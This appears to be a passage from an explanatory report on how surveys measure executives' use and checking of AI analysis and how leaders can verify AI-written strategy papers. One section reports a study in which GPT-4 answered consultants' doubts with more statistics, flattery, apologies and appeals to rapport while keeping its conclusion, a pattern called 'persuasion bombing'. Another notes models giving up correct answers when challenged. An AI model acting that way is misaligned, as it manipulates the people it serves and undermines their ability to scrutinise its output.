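Capgemini avoided this problem by surveying only C-level executives, 100 of them chief executives. But such a survey can't measure what analysts checked before a paper reached those executives. A company where analysts check every source and the chief executive checks none would look careless if only the chief executive answered.

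### What counts as use

A US Census Bureau survey gives a good measure of how much wording matters. From September 2023, it asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the last two weeks. In November 2025, the bureau changed the question to ask about AI use in "any of its business functions". According to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), the measured rate rose from about 10% to 17%.

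Very little of that jump can be real growth. Allen reports that use, as measured by the old question, rose by 3.9 points in the year to September 2025. At that pace, a seven-point rise would have taken about 21 months. Comparing the survey's figures of 5% for February 2024 and 18% for December 2025 therefore makes growth look about twice as fast as it was. The rate steadied after the change, and the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts it between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026.

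The effect varied by industry. Allen found that reported use rose by 10.6 percentage points (a 47% increase) in professional services and by 7.5 points (a 159% increase) in manufacturing. Manufacturers presumably used AI much more in the office than on the production line, and the old question didn't cover office use. So no single correction factor can convert answers to one question into answers to the other.

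European data suggest that the new American question may still miss many firms that use AI. In Europe, the share of firms using AI for any business purpose is, on average, five times the share using it in production. The St. Louis Fed economists applied the European pattern to early 2025 and predicted that 34% of American firms used AI for some purpose, twice the rate the new question found. One possible reason is that the European survey lists eight specific technologies, while the American one asks a general question with a few examples. A list can remind people of things they wouldn't otherwise have counted as AI.

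A leader might answer no to "Do you use AI in strategic decisions?" but then select "read an AI-written summary of a board paper" from a list of uses. Lists could also raise reported checking, especially if they included easy items such as "read the output carefully".

In its published question, Capgemini asked whether executives used AI tools in their role "to support or inform strategic, C-level decision-making". But it defined AI broadly enough to include older machine learning, such as a dashboard that predicts quarterly earnings for a finance chief. Some of the 59% who said yes may therefore have meant forecasting software that their finance teams had tested for years.

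In SAS's survey, answers also varied with the kind of AI. Semafor reports that three-quarters of the respondents trusted generative AI, but only 66% trusted agentic AI, which can carry out tasks with some autonomy. A survey question that refers only to "AI" leaves each respondent to decide which kind to consider.

### Confidence, habit, policy or the last decision

Suppose the heat pump company's chief executive is confident in AI, usually checks its output and has no formal checking system at work, but approved the Polish paper without opening any of its sources. Workiva would count the executive as confident, Charter would count a regular checker, and Capgemini would count an organisation without a system. All three results would be accurate, but none would show that a €60 million decision rested on an unchecked paper.

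Respondents may also not know the policy they are asked about. In the Census Bureau's survey, about 10–11% of respondents said they didn't know whether their business used AI, according to Allen. A marketing chief may be even less likely to know whether the technology department has a system for validating AI output, and may answer "no" because they have never seen one.

Which answers count as use can change the gap as much as what the question asks about. If only the active users in Capgemini's survey count, use is eight points below the share of organisations with a checking system. Adding selective users puts use 34 points above that share, and also adding the executives who were experimenting puts it 65 points above.

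Capgemini's four options also included no obvious choice for a leader with no interest in AI. The last option was "interested but lack clarity on practical use", and the four published shares add to 99%. By contrast, a quarter of the executives in the four-country survey by Yotzov and colleagues reported no AI use in a typical week.

People also disagree about what options such as "always", "often" and "usually" mean. One leader may say "often" after checking half of all outputs, while another says it only after checking nine out of ten. Combining "always" with "often" hides the difference between someone who checks everything and someone who skips the Polish paper. Counting only "always" as checking could bring the gap back up to 36 points, as the last row of the table shows.

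### How much could be chance

A survey of a few hundred leaders would give a slightly different answer if someone repeated it with other leaders. For a random sample, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n)

where p is the share who gave an answer and n is the number of people asked. About 95% of random samples give a result within this margin of the true figure.

In Charter's survey of 503 executives, 32.8% trust AI over their own judgment. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.328 × 0.672/503), or about 4 points. The same formula gives a margin of 7 points for Confluent's 62%, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 69% even under ideal conditions.

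The margin of error for a difference between two groups depends on the sampling error in both. Charter found that 34.8% of its 1,547 managers trusted AI more than themselves, compared with 32.8% of its 503 executives. The margin for that two-point difference is 1.96 × √(0.328 × 0.672/503 + 0.348 × 0.652/1,547), or 4.7 points. Executives could be anywhere from about 7 points less trusting than managers to about 3 points more trusting, so the survey doesn't show whether the two groups differ. Executives differed from staff without managerial duties by 16.5 points, with a margin of 4.3, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for that difference.

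Capgemini reports that active use is nearly twice as high among chief executives (17%) as among "other" C-suite executives (10%), a group that excludes technology chiefs. This comparison is uncertain because the sample included only 100 chief executives. The margin of error on the 17% alone is 7.4 points, which is larger than the 7-point difference between the groups.

These margins of error are too small for most business surveys, because the formula assumes that every leader had a known chance of being selected. Companies often buy respondents from opt-in panels, whose members signed up to answer questions, usually for money. For example, Perficient's *2025 State of GenAI in the Workforce* (2025) surveyed 1,054 office workers whom a panel company had "recruited, screened, and paid". Busy chief executives may rarely join such panels, so the impostors that Yotzov and colleagues warned about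 could make up a larger share of the respondents who claim to be executives.

Suppose a survey of 200 leaders finds that 62% use AI for decisions, but 50 of the respondents aren't leaders, and 90% of those 50 answered yes. Then only 53% of the actual leaders said yes. The calculated margin of error is 7 points, but the estimate is 9 points too high. Surveying 800 people from the same panel would halve the margin to about 3 points without reducing the 9-point error. The larger survey would be more misleading, because its smaller margin would make the wrong estimate look precise.

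### Sixteen people reported as 76%

Perspective AI's *Executive AI Adoption* says that 76% of leaders have systematic processes for verifying AI output. The company interviewed 21 people in June 2025, so 76% is 16 people. One more yes would have raised the result to 81%.

A version of the margin formula suited to small samples gives a range from 55% to 89%, and even that understates the uncertainty because the 21 people were not a random sample. Participants needed direct experience with AI tools or AI-influenced decisions, and according to the report they may not represent senior leaders in general. The report describes them as C-suite executives and senior decision-makers, but quotes several vice presidents and a product manager. Its breakdown by industry (35%, 25%, 15%, 15% and 10%) fits 20 people but not 21.

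The interviews are more useful for showing what people mean by verification. One senior vice president asked for the source document and judged whether it was reliable. A marketing chief said that output sometimes needs a double check because it "just doesn't sound right". The report praises both, but the marketing chief gave a reason to start checking and didn't mention testing the output against anything else. If both people counted towards the 76%, the figure combines verification with a feeling that something is wrong.

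The report also says that human judgment "consistently provides superior outcomes" when it conflicts with AI. Its evidence is that the executives preferred their own judgment in every disagreement they described. It didn't compare the results of those decisions with what would have happened if they had followed the AI.

### When honest answers are embarrassing

People tend to answer surveys in ways that make them look good, which researchers call social desirability bias. It can affect anonymous surveys too, because some people don't want to admit a habit even to themselves. Some leaders may have reasons to hide their AI use, and few want to say that they approved a major investment without checking the figures. The bias can therefore lower reported use and raise reported checking, and both errors make unchecked use look rarer than it is.

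The best-known attempt to measure how much people underreport AI use is *Underreporting of AI use*, which Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas presented at a conference in April 2026. They surveyed 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago. About 60% said they used AI themselves, but 90% said their peers did. The two figures should estimate the same thing, according to the University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use*, because every respondent is also one of the peers. When the researchers asked a separate group of students (98, according to The Hechinger Report) to explain the gap, most pointed to shame or the fear of seeming incompetent.

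The 30-point gap may be weaker evidence of dishonesty than it seems. In Chicago Booth Review's podcast *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), Imas described asking students about a "representative friend". The Hechinger Report says that 90% believed the average student used AI. If 60% of students use AI, a typical student uses it, and every respondent could truthfully say so. In that case, the 90% isn't an estimate of how many students use AI.

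The answers about frequency are harder to explain this way. Students' median estimate for their peers was four to five days a week, while the most common answer about themselves was zero to one. Even so, students may have overestimated how much their peers use AI, as they often do with classmates' drinking, and the researchers acknowledged this possibility. Imas thinks the true share of users is close to 90%, but said confirming it would take data on what students actually do on their computers.

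In *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, Nguyen and Goto (2024) found almost three times as much AI cheating among Vietnamese undergraduates when they used a list experiment as when they asked students directly. In a list experiment, one group sees a few harmless statements and reports only how many are true of them. Another group sees the same statements plus a sensitive one. If the averages are 1.8 and 2.1, about 30% of the second group must have counted the sensitive statement, but nobody has admitted to it individually.

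Senior leaders don't face a teacher who might punish them, so the student results may not apply to their use of AI. Imas told the podcast that the bias could reverse in workplaces that encourage AI, with people claiming to use it more than they do. Allen suggests that senior leaders may now feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency. The bias in reports of checking is clearer. Leaders probably overstate how much they check, because even one who wants to seem enthusiastic about AI gains little by admitting carelessness.

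In the earlier example, exaggerated claims of checking could matter more than whether leaders hide or inflate their AI use. Suppose 79% of the 600 users say they check regularly, but only 60% do. Then 240 of the 1,000 leaders, or 24%, use AI without regular checking, nearly double the 12.6% in the table. If another 100 leaders use AI but hide it, and they check as often as the other users, the share rises to 28%. If instead 100 of the 600 only pretend to use AI, the share falls to 20%.

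### What sponsors ask and what the press repeats

A sponsor can influence a survey's findings just by choosing the questions. Besides its question about real-time data, Confluent asked about investment in data streaming, which it sells, and found that 67% of leaders planned to spend more. AlphaSense promotes "decision-grade AI", which it describes as output that a professional can check once and stand behind, so it benefits from showing that users spend a lot of effort on checking. A consulting firm that advises on AI governance benefits from showing that few organisations have a checking system. A company might hear from one vendor that its leaders check too much and from another that they check too little, and both vendors could be reporting their data honestly.

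The wording may change again after the survey. Finance Derivative's *UK bosses can’t make decisions without AI* reported that 62% of leaders used AI to make "the majority of their decisions". Confluent's own page lacks this stronger wording. Decision Marketing published several nearly identical passages, so both outlets probably copied a Confluent press release, and the stronger wording likely came from there. Milburn went further and changed "use" to "rely on".

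By October 2026, EconoTimes' *Confluent Director Says 62% of Executives Use AI in Decisions* (2026) was reporting that 62% of executives used AI to make decisions, based on a newspaper commentary by a Confluent director. The article said "decisions" where Finance Derivative had said "most decisions", and it omitted that the survey covered 200 people in Britain. A leader who used AI for one decision all year would fit EconoTimes' description but not Finance Derivative's. Only the original questionnaire can show which statement the 200 leaders agreed with.

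The text in Finance Derivative also says that "millions of UK bosses" have handed key decisions to AI. A sample of 200 chief executives, managing directors and other C-level leaders can't support a claim about millions of bosses, most of whom would have to run very small businesses.

The headline in Compare the Cloud similarly changed Workiva's result, stating that a quarter of finance executives "have watched AI errors reach their boards". Workiva asked about errors that reached external audiences or board members, so some may never have reached a board.

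### A better survey

A better survey would ask each leader about one recent event. Researchers could confirm respondents' jobs by telephone, as Yotzov and colleagues did, and include leaders who don't use AI. They would then ask about the last acquisition, market entry or major investment that the leader helped decide:

1. Did AI produce any of the analysis, wholly or partly? (Yes, no or don't know.)
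2. Which figure or claim in the analysis mattered most to the decision?
3. Did anyone check that claim before the decision, and if so, who?
4. What did they check it against: a source document, a recalculation, an independent expert, another AI system or nothing else?
5. What changed as a result?

Asking leaders about their last decision stops them from choosing the one they handled most carefully. It also makes "don't know" informative, because a director who can't say whether AI wrote part of a paper probably didn't ask for it to be checked. The fourth question separates verification from rereading, and an analyst's check would count even if the chief executive did none.

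Leaders could still exaggerate, so the researchers would need to compare some of the answers with logs or documents. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 leaders say AI contributed to their last decision, and 474 of those say someone checked the most important claim. The researchers choose 100 of the 474 at random and ask for the board paper, its earlier drafts and the records of who opened the source files. If they find evidence of a check in 60 cases, they can estimate that about 284 of the 474 claims were checked. That leaves 316 leaders, or about 32% of the full sample, who relied on an unchecked claim, compared with 12.6% based on the answers alone. With only 100 cases, the uncertainty range is roughly 27% to 36%.

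A list experiment would avoid the need for confidential documents but would require far more leaders. If the number of statements that people count typically varies by about one, a margin of error of 5 percentage points requires around 6,000 respondents. In a review, the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and coauthors also warn that some methods of this kind confuse respondents or make a question seem more sensitive.

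Documents have limits too. A log can show that someone opened a market report but not that they compared the right figure, and a phone call to an expert may leave no record at all. Researchers would probably not see any papers until a deal had closed. Companies that agreed to share them would probably be more careful than most, so the true share of unchecked decisions could be higher than the documents suggest.

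## How do leaders check AI-generated analysis, and what does each check catch?

Opening the sources catches wrong facts, and redoing the calculations catches wrong sums. To find bad reasoning and missing options, leaders need people who know the subject, or a second analysis that starts from scratch. Another AI system can review a paper in minutes and will find some additional errors, but different models make many of the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

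The table shows seven checks applied to the Danish company's twelve-page paper on Poland, assuming it contains 100 factual claims. The costs are rough guesses.

| Check | What it needs | What it catches | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forming a view first | The question, before the paper | Missing options, flattering framing, odd numbers | Whatever the leader doesn't know either | An hour |
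| Tracing claims to sources | The cited documents | Invented sources, misquoted figures, stale facts | Bad reasoning, omissions | 10 minutes a claim |
| Recalculating | The original data | Wrong sums, units and growth rates | Bad data | Half a day |
| Testing assumptions | A working spreadsheet and plausible ranges | Conclusions that hang on one hopeful number | Assumptions nobody listed | Half a day |
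| Staff or expert review | Specific questions | Implausible claims, missing risks | Errors outside the reviewer's field | A few days, plus fees |
| Independent second analysis | The question and the files, without the first paper | Faulty inference, missing options | Errors in sources both teams used | Two to three weeks, perhaps €50,000 |
| AI cross-check | The paper, ideally with its sources | Contradictions, some factual errors | Errors the models share, most omissions | Minutes, plus time for false alarms |

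### Before opening the paper

A leader who reads the AI's recommendation first can't easily find out what they would have thought without it, so it helps to write half a page beforehand with the expected answer, a range for the important numbers, the options worth considering and the evidence that would change their mind. The Danish chief executive might write that the Polish market will grow by 3–5% a year and that Romania deserves a look. If the paper uses a figure of 8% and leaves Romania out, the chief executive has two discrepancies to investigate. Neither proves that the AI made an error, because the chief executive may be wrong.

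Dobra-Kiel's article for the World Economic Forum gives similar advice. She also warns that companies using the same models may develop the same blind spots. In that case, looking at what competitors do wouldn't reveal the missing option. The main drawback of writing a view down is that people tend to defend what they have written.

### Opening the sources and redoing the sums

Leaders rarely question where their information comes from, according to Deloitte. To trace a claim, a reviewer compares its number, unit, year and country with the cited document and looks for a newer version of that document. At ten minutes per claim, tracing 100 claims takes about 17 hours.

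A faster plan is to trace the 20 claims that matter most to the decision and a random 20 of the other 80, which takes less than seven hours. If 8 of those 80 are wrong, the random sample has a 91% chance of including at least one of them, and finding one is a good reason to check the rest.

A checker who finds the same sales figure in two market reports has confirmed it only once if both reports took it from the same trade association.

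A checker who recalculates a figure should start from the original data, because following the formulas in the AI's spreadsheet can reproduce its mistakes. Suppose Polish heat pump sales rose from 95,000 to 140,000 in five years, or by 47.4%. Dividing by five gives 9.5% a year, but a forecast needs the compound rate, which is (140/95)^(1/5) − 1, or 8.1%. Using the wrong rate in a ten-year forecast would overstate the market in the final year by about 14%. The recalculation confirms that the market grew by about 8% a year but can't show whether that growth will continue.

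### Testing the assumptions

A sensitivity test changes the uncertain numbers to see whether the conclusion still holds. Suppose the plant costs €60 million, the company earns €400 per pump before paying for the plant, and it wins 8% of a market that starts at 140,000 pumps a year. If the market grows by 8% a year, the company earns €64.9 million over ten years (ignoring interest), and the plant pays for itself. At 4% growth, it earns only €53.8 million. The plant breaks even at about 6.3% growth, so the board should ask how sure anyone is that growth will stay above that rate.

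Changing one number at a time can hide a problem. With 7% growth the company earns €61.9 million, and with a 7.5% market share it earns €60.8 million. Either amount is enough to recover the plant's cost. If both happen, the company earns €58.0 million, which isn't enough.

AI can run hundreds of these cases quickly, but people should take the ranges from outside evidence, such as the distributors' interviews. Some leaders also use AI to look for weak assumptions. Capgemini Research Institute describes a Finnish board chair who used ChatGPT during meetings to test assumptions and generate alternatives to management's proposals. It also quotes Kelly Jones, chief people officer at Cisco, who asks AI why an idea of hers wouldn't work. Such questions may bring up a risk that nobody had listed, but AI-generated objections need as much checking as AI-generated recommendations.

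### Asking other people

Reviewers are more useful when they get specific questions. The Danish company could ask a lawyer in Warsaw whether the subsidy covers imported pumps, and ask two distributors what growth they expect. It should ask before showing them the paper's answers, which might influence theirs. Staff cost less than outside experts, but they may know which answer the sponsoring executive wants.

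AI may be reducing this kind of review, giving fewer colleagues the chance to object. In a Confluent survey, 65% of British leaders said decision-making had become less collaborative since they adopted AI, according to Decision Marketing.

For an independent second analysis, another team gets the question and the files but not the first paper. A broad question such as "Where in central Europe should we invest €60 million, if anywhere?" lets the team recommend Romania, which it couldn't do if asked only "Is Poland a good market?" Wherever the two analyses differ, someone can trace the difference to a source or an assumption. If the same AI model drafted both papers, however, they may share a mistake that comparing them won't reveal.

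### When the AI contradicts the leader

In the Capgemini Research Institute survey, 56% of executives said they go back to the AI when it contradicts them, which Capgemini counts as collaborating with AI. 27% said they take the disagreement to their team.

Only the team discussion is sure to bring in knowledge that neither the leader nor the AI already had. Working through the AI's reasoning can still help, because it may narrow a vague disagreement to a single claim that someone can check. If the chief executive expects 4% growth and the AI forecasts 8%, the difference may depend on whether the year of high gas prices was typical. Looking at sales in other years is then better than continuing to question the AI, because its answers may persuade the leader without testing the claim.

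The survey's five answers add up to 100%, so each executive apparently chose only one, though many probably do several of these things. Overriding the AI, as 16% do, may be reasonable if the leader has evidence the AI lacked.

### Asking the same system again

Asking an AI system "Are you sure?" gives it no new information. Its training is the same as before, and in the same conversation its first answer is also part of its input. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) cites several studies in which even the best models of the time struggled to detect their own mistakes.

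*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) measured how well a model detected its own errors on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The model did only modestly well on the part of the test where it was most prone to change its answers. Under the usual statistical assumptions, the published scores for that part imply that it rejected about 66% of its wrong answers but also about 45% of its right ones. In a paper with 10 wrong claims and 90 right ones, a check of that quality would flag about 47 claims, only 7 of them wrong. On trivia questions, the model was strongly biased towards approving its own answers.

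*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that models became less able to recognise correct answers as the rounds of checking went on. A leader who keeps asking a model to recheck its answer may end up with a worse one.

Starting several fresh conversations and comparing the answers is only a little better. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that a model's agreement with itself was a weak sign that its answer was right. Agreement was least useful for the most consistent of the leading models, which was overconfident without being more accurate.

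### Using a second AI

British business leaders are using one AI system to fact-check another, even though they know AI makes mistakes, according to Woollacott's article on GWI's research. The headline's description of this as "an accident waiting to happen" seems too harsh if leaders also use other checks. A second system can read 100 claims in the time a person needs for one, and it may catch contradictions between pages.

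The best direct test is in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026). Song planted five errors in each of 30 texts written by Claude Opus 4.6, a mix of computer code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by Claude, each in a fresh session, found 64 of the 150 errors (43%). One review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 85 (57%).

The gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using a different model. On the 29 texts where the comparison was possible, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. A lightweight model from another company, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

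In an average review, GPT-5.4 found 58% of factual errors and 53% of internal contradictions, but only 26% of errors about missing context and 21% of missing functions. In a paper on Poland, it would be much more likely to catch an inconsistent sales figure than the fact that nobody had considered Romania.

False alarms are a problem. In a typical review, only 29% of GPT-5.4's findings matched an error Song had planted, though some of the others may have been genuine errors too. AI reviewers from other companies also flagged real features and tools as non-existent, perhaps because those were missing from their training data. For the same reason, a second AI might report that a new Polish subsidy doesn't exist.

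Song's experiment was small, its texts were in Korean, and its automatic scoring program could credit a reviewer who pointed to the right line but didn't identify the error. Newer models have replaced the ones Song tested and would probably find more errors.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Agreement between two models is weaker evidence that a claim is right if the models tend to make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors do overlap, especially when the models come from the same developer or are individually accurate. Better models may therefore make fewer errors but share a larger proportion of them. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, Song notes, compared with the third expected by chance on a question with four options.

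*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an even larger overlap. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of answers right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority often outvoted it. When models disagree, the sensible response is therefore to read the statute, since counting votes can't identify which model is right.

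Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much a panel of models is worth. The nine models came from seven families, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The number of independent votes is then

9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

and no number of further models with the same correlation could raise it above 2.6. When all nine gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

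Those tests had short questions with fixed answers, but strategy depends more on interpretation and forecasting. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models diagnosed why school pupils were going wrong in maths tutoring conversations. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.76–0.78 with each other but only 0.52–0.60 with the human consensus. A leader who saw only the models' answers would have trusted the diagnoses too much.

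For forecasts, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1–0.3 between human forecasters. The contrast may be exaggerated, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, and two who always answered "50%" would have perfectly correlated errors. The human range also comes from other research, which may have measured it differently. But all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. If current models share that tendency, two of them could give the same optimistic answer when asked whether the Polish market will keep growing.

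### What a second check adds

Suppose 10 of the paper's 100 claims are wrong and a first check catches 60% of the errors, leaving 4. A second, fully independent check that also catches 60% of errors leaves 1.6. If the second check instead misses 3 of the 4 remaining errors, it still catches 6 of the original 10 when used alone, but the first check had already found 5 of those.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the cases in between. If the two checks miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the errors, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is

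p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

When p₁ and p₂ are both 0.4, this equals 0.16 + 0.24ρ. The case with 3 errors left corresponds to a correlation of about 0.58.

Gorbett and colleagues also measured such correlations by having 15 models judge the same claims and reading their verdicts from the models' internal signals. With one method, the correlation averaged 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. Putting these values into the formula gives the following results for the Polish paper:

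| Second check | Correlation with the first | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4 |
| Catches 60%, independent | 0 | 1.6 |
| Catches 60%, different model family | 0.26 | 2.2 |
| Catches 60%, same model family | 0.36 | 2.5 |
| Catches 60%, misses three-quarters of what the first missed | 0.58 | 3 |
| Catches 80%, same model family | 0.36 | 1.5 |

Switching to a checker from a different model family removes only about 0.2 errors, while switching to a more accurate checker removes one. Gorbett and colleagues also found little benefit from mixing families. It cut the share of false claims that both models accepted only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the signals the share rose slightly. A company choosing a second AI should therefore care more about its accuracy than about who made it.

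The remaining errors matter most when the decision depends on several claims. Suppose it depends on five, and errors are equally likely anywhere in the paper. The chance that at least one of the five is still wrong is about 18% after one check, 14% after adding the overlapping check, and 8% after adding the independent one.

An AI cross-check is more independent if the second system gets the source documents and must quote the passage behind each claim. That system can then do much of the tedious work of tracing sources, and a person can confirm each quotation in seconds. A second system without the documents can only give another opinion based on similar training data. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* similarly concludes that reliability has to come from better models or from grounding answers in sources, not from consensus.

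### How much checking a decision deserves

Checking takes time that companies hoped AI would save. *Fact-Checking AI is Taking Up More of CFOs' and Finance Teams' Time* (Bramwell, 2026) reports a Datarails survey in which the vast majority of finance chiefs didn't trust AI to produce material ready for the board. Onrec reports an estimate that mistrust of AI could cost large British businesses £29 billion a year in unrealised value, because employees check or redo AI-generated work. UnlikelyAI, an AI company, commissioned the research behind that estimate. Time spent checking is also not wasted if it prevents a bad investment.

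A check is worth its cost if

chance that it changes the decision for the better × loss avoided > cost of the check

The loss should include only what the company couldn't get back. If the company would lose €30 million on a failed Polish plant after selling the building and machines, a second analysis costing €50,000 pays for itself if it has at least a 0.17% chance of preventing that loss. If the company instead signs a one-year contract with a distributor and could lose €400,000, the chance must be at least 12.5%. Nobody knows these chances precisely, but judging whether one is above 0.17% is much easier than estimating it.

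| Decision | Example | Reasonable checks |
|---|---|---|
| Small and easy to reverse | Testing an advertisement in Kraków | AI cross-check and a look at the main figure |
| Large but easy to reverse | A one-year export contract | Trace and recalculate the claims that matter most |
| Small but hard to reverse | Giving a distributor exclusive rights for ten years | The same, plus a lawyer and a written view beforehand |
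| Large and hard to reverse | Building the plant | All seven |

The exclusive contract costs almost nothing to sign, so a company that looks only at the budget would check it too lightly. Leaders can also sometimes make a decision easier to reverse. For example, exporting to Poland for a year before building would produce real sales figures, which are better evidence of demand than further review of the forecast could provide.

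When leaders check an analysis matters as much as how thoroughly they check it. The internal auditors in Workiva's survey found AI errors that had already reached the board or people outside the company. Although a company can correct a published report, canceling a plant after construction has begun costs money.

### What a leader can delegate

Leaders can delegate source tracing, recalculation, the AI cross-check and the spreadsheet work for a sensitivity test. The analyst who wrote the paper shouldn't do these jobs, and the executive sponsoring the project shouldn't choose the outside expert. Leaders can also commission the second analysis without taking part in it, but they should approve the wording of the question.

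Leaders have to form their own view themselves and decide which claims would change the decision. An analyst who doesn't know that the board cares most about a subsidy, for example, may spend the day checking population figures. Even at a company with a formal review system, leaders then have to judge whether the remaining doubt is acceptable.

A checker who says "We checked the numbers" could have tested five claims or all 100. They should provide a short list of the claims they tested, what they tested them against, what they found and which claims they didn't test. The leader can then pick one important figure and ask to see its source during the meeting. If nobody in the room can find the source within ten minutes, the board should postpone the vote.

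## Do experienced decision-makers catch AI errors when tested?

Experienced decision-makers often miss AI errors when tested. In experiments, executives made worse forecasts after consulting ChatGPT, consultants did worse with AI on a task beyond its abilities, and most members of the public who asked an AI for help accepted its wrong answers. But AI has also improved people's judgment, including in an experiment on screening new ventures. Most of this evidence comes from people who aren't senior leaders. In the main experiment on executives, participants predicted a share price, which is very different from deciding whether to approve an acquisition.

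### How experiments measure overreliance

Many experiments on AI borrow their design from research on human advice, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025). A "judge" receives advice from an "advisor" and decides what to do with it. Researchers then count how often people switch to the AI's answer, or calculate how far they move towards it. This second measure, the weight of advice, is

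(final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If the Danish chief executive expects the Polish market to grow by 4% a year, reads an AI forecast of 8% and settles on 7%, the weight given to the AI's forecast is 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75. The AI may be right, so to detect overreliance, researchers need cases where they know it is wrong. They also need to count how often people reject good advice, since someone who ignores every AI answer never overrelies on AI but gains nothing from it.

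### Executives forecasting a share price

Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research*, a Harvard Business Review article, asked nearly 300 managers and executives to forecast Nvidia's share price. Çelebi (2025), in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, reports over 300 participants. Each participant saw a chart of the recent price and privately wrote down a forecast for one month ahead. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to either discuss the question with peers or consult ChatGPT without talking to peers.

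The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and overconfident, and their new forecasts were less accurate than their first ones. Those who talked to peers became more cautious, and their forecasts improved.

The result on accuracy is weaker than a sample of 300 suggests, because everyone was predicting the same price, so there was only one outcome to test the forecasts against. Suppose the price is $100, the ChatGPT users forecast $110 and the people who talked to peers forecast $104. The peer group is more accurate if the price ends the month at $103, but the ChatGPT group is more accurate if it ends at $112. The evidence for the shift towards optimism is stronger, because it doesn't depend on what the price did afterwards.

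In a separate study, *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) also found that AI stock forecasts were too optimistic, with ranges that were too narrow. The models extended past trends too far, although the returns of individual stocks tend to reverse. Nvidia's price had risen a great deal, so a model that extends trends this way would probably predict further gains. A similar error could lead a model to forecast a decade of growth from one year of strong heat pump sales, though the study tested only stock returns.

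Executives may be especially poor at correcting AI forecasts that are too optimistic, because such forecasts may look about right to them. In *Optimism and Overconfidence of Strategic Decision Makers*, Chochoiek, Rosendahl Huber and Sloof (2025) report that managers and entrepreneurs in a survey of 2,404 people were on average more optimistic than employees. The survey was not about AI.

The Nvidia experiment tested whether executives would resist a bad forecast. It provides little evidence about verification, because executives couldn't look up next month's share price in any document. An executive who was swayed by the forecast might still find a misquoted sales figure by opening the market report.

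### Consultants who argued with the AI

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 Boston Consulting Group employees. On tasks outside the AI's abilities, using it lowered the quality of their judgment by 19 percentage points. Management consultants' work resembles the analyst's job in the Danish company more than the board's.

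Dell'Acqua's team attributed the drop to overreliance but didn't examine which features of the AI's answers caused it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* proposes a possible cause. Models giving practical advice tend to leave out warnings about what the evidence can't prove about cause and effect. The 19-point drop applies only to tasks the AI handled badly, which are hard for a consultant or a board to identify beforehand.

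Another study of BCG consultants looked at what happened when they tried to check the AI's output. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes how Kate Kellogg of MIT Sloan and colleagues at Harvard and Warwick followed 72 consultants using GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and logged 4,339 prompts. The consultants had to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment, which is closer to a strategic decision than most laboratory tasks.

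When consultants questioned a recommendation from GPT-4, the model produced more statistics to support it. If they persisted, its replies included apologies, flattery and promises of transparency, but the conclusion stayed the same. Further questions brought a wider mix of appeals to the model's credibility, its logic and its rapport with the user. This behaviour, which the researchers call "persuasion bombing", is a risk for the many executives in Capgemini's survey who go back to the AI when its output contradicts them.

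Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports 244 consultants instead of 72, probably because only 72 tried to validate the output. Walsh doesn't describe a comparison group, so the logs show how GPT-4 responded to doubt but not how many consultants would have chosen a better brand if it had responded differently. Stephen Downes, a researcher on online learning, doubts that the task had a correct answer. If it didn't, GPT-4 may sometimes have been defending a reasonable choice.

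Newer models sometimes give in when challenged. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) had AI models persuade people of particular answers, and dropped six questions on which a model gave in most often. A model that gives in easily is no better as a check, since it may abandon a correct answer as readily as a wrong one.

### What "80% followed the wrong answer" means

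The best-known figure on overreliance comes from *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), by Shaw and Nave of the Wharton business school. Participants in its three experiments were volunteers from a university laboratory's pool and the general public, not executives. They answered seven puzzles designed so that the obvious answer is wrong. In the most famous puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

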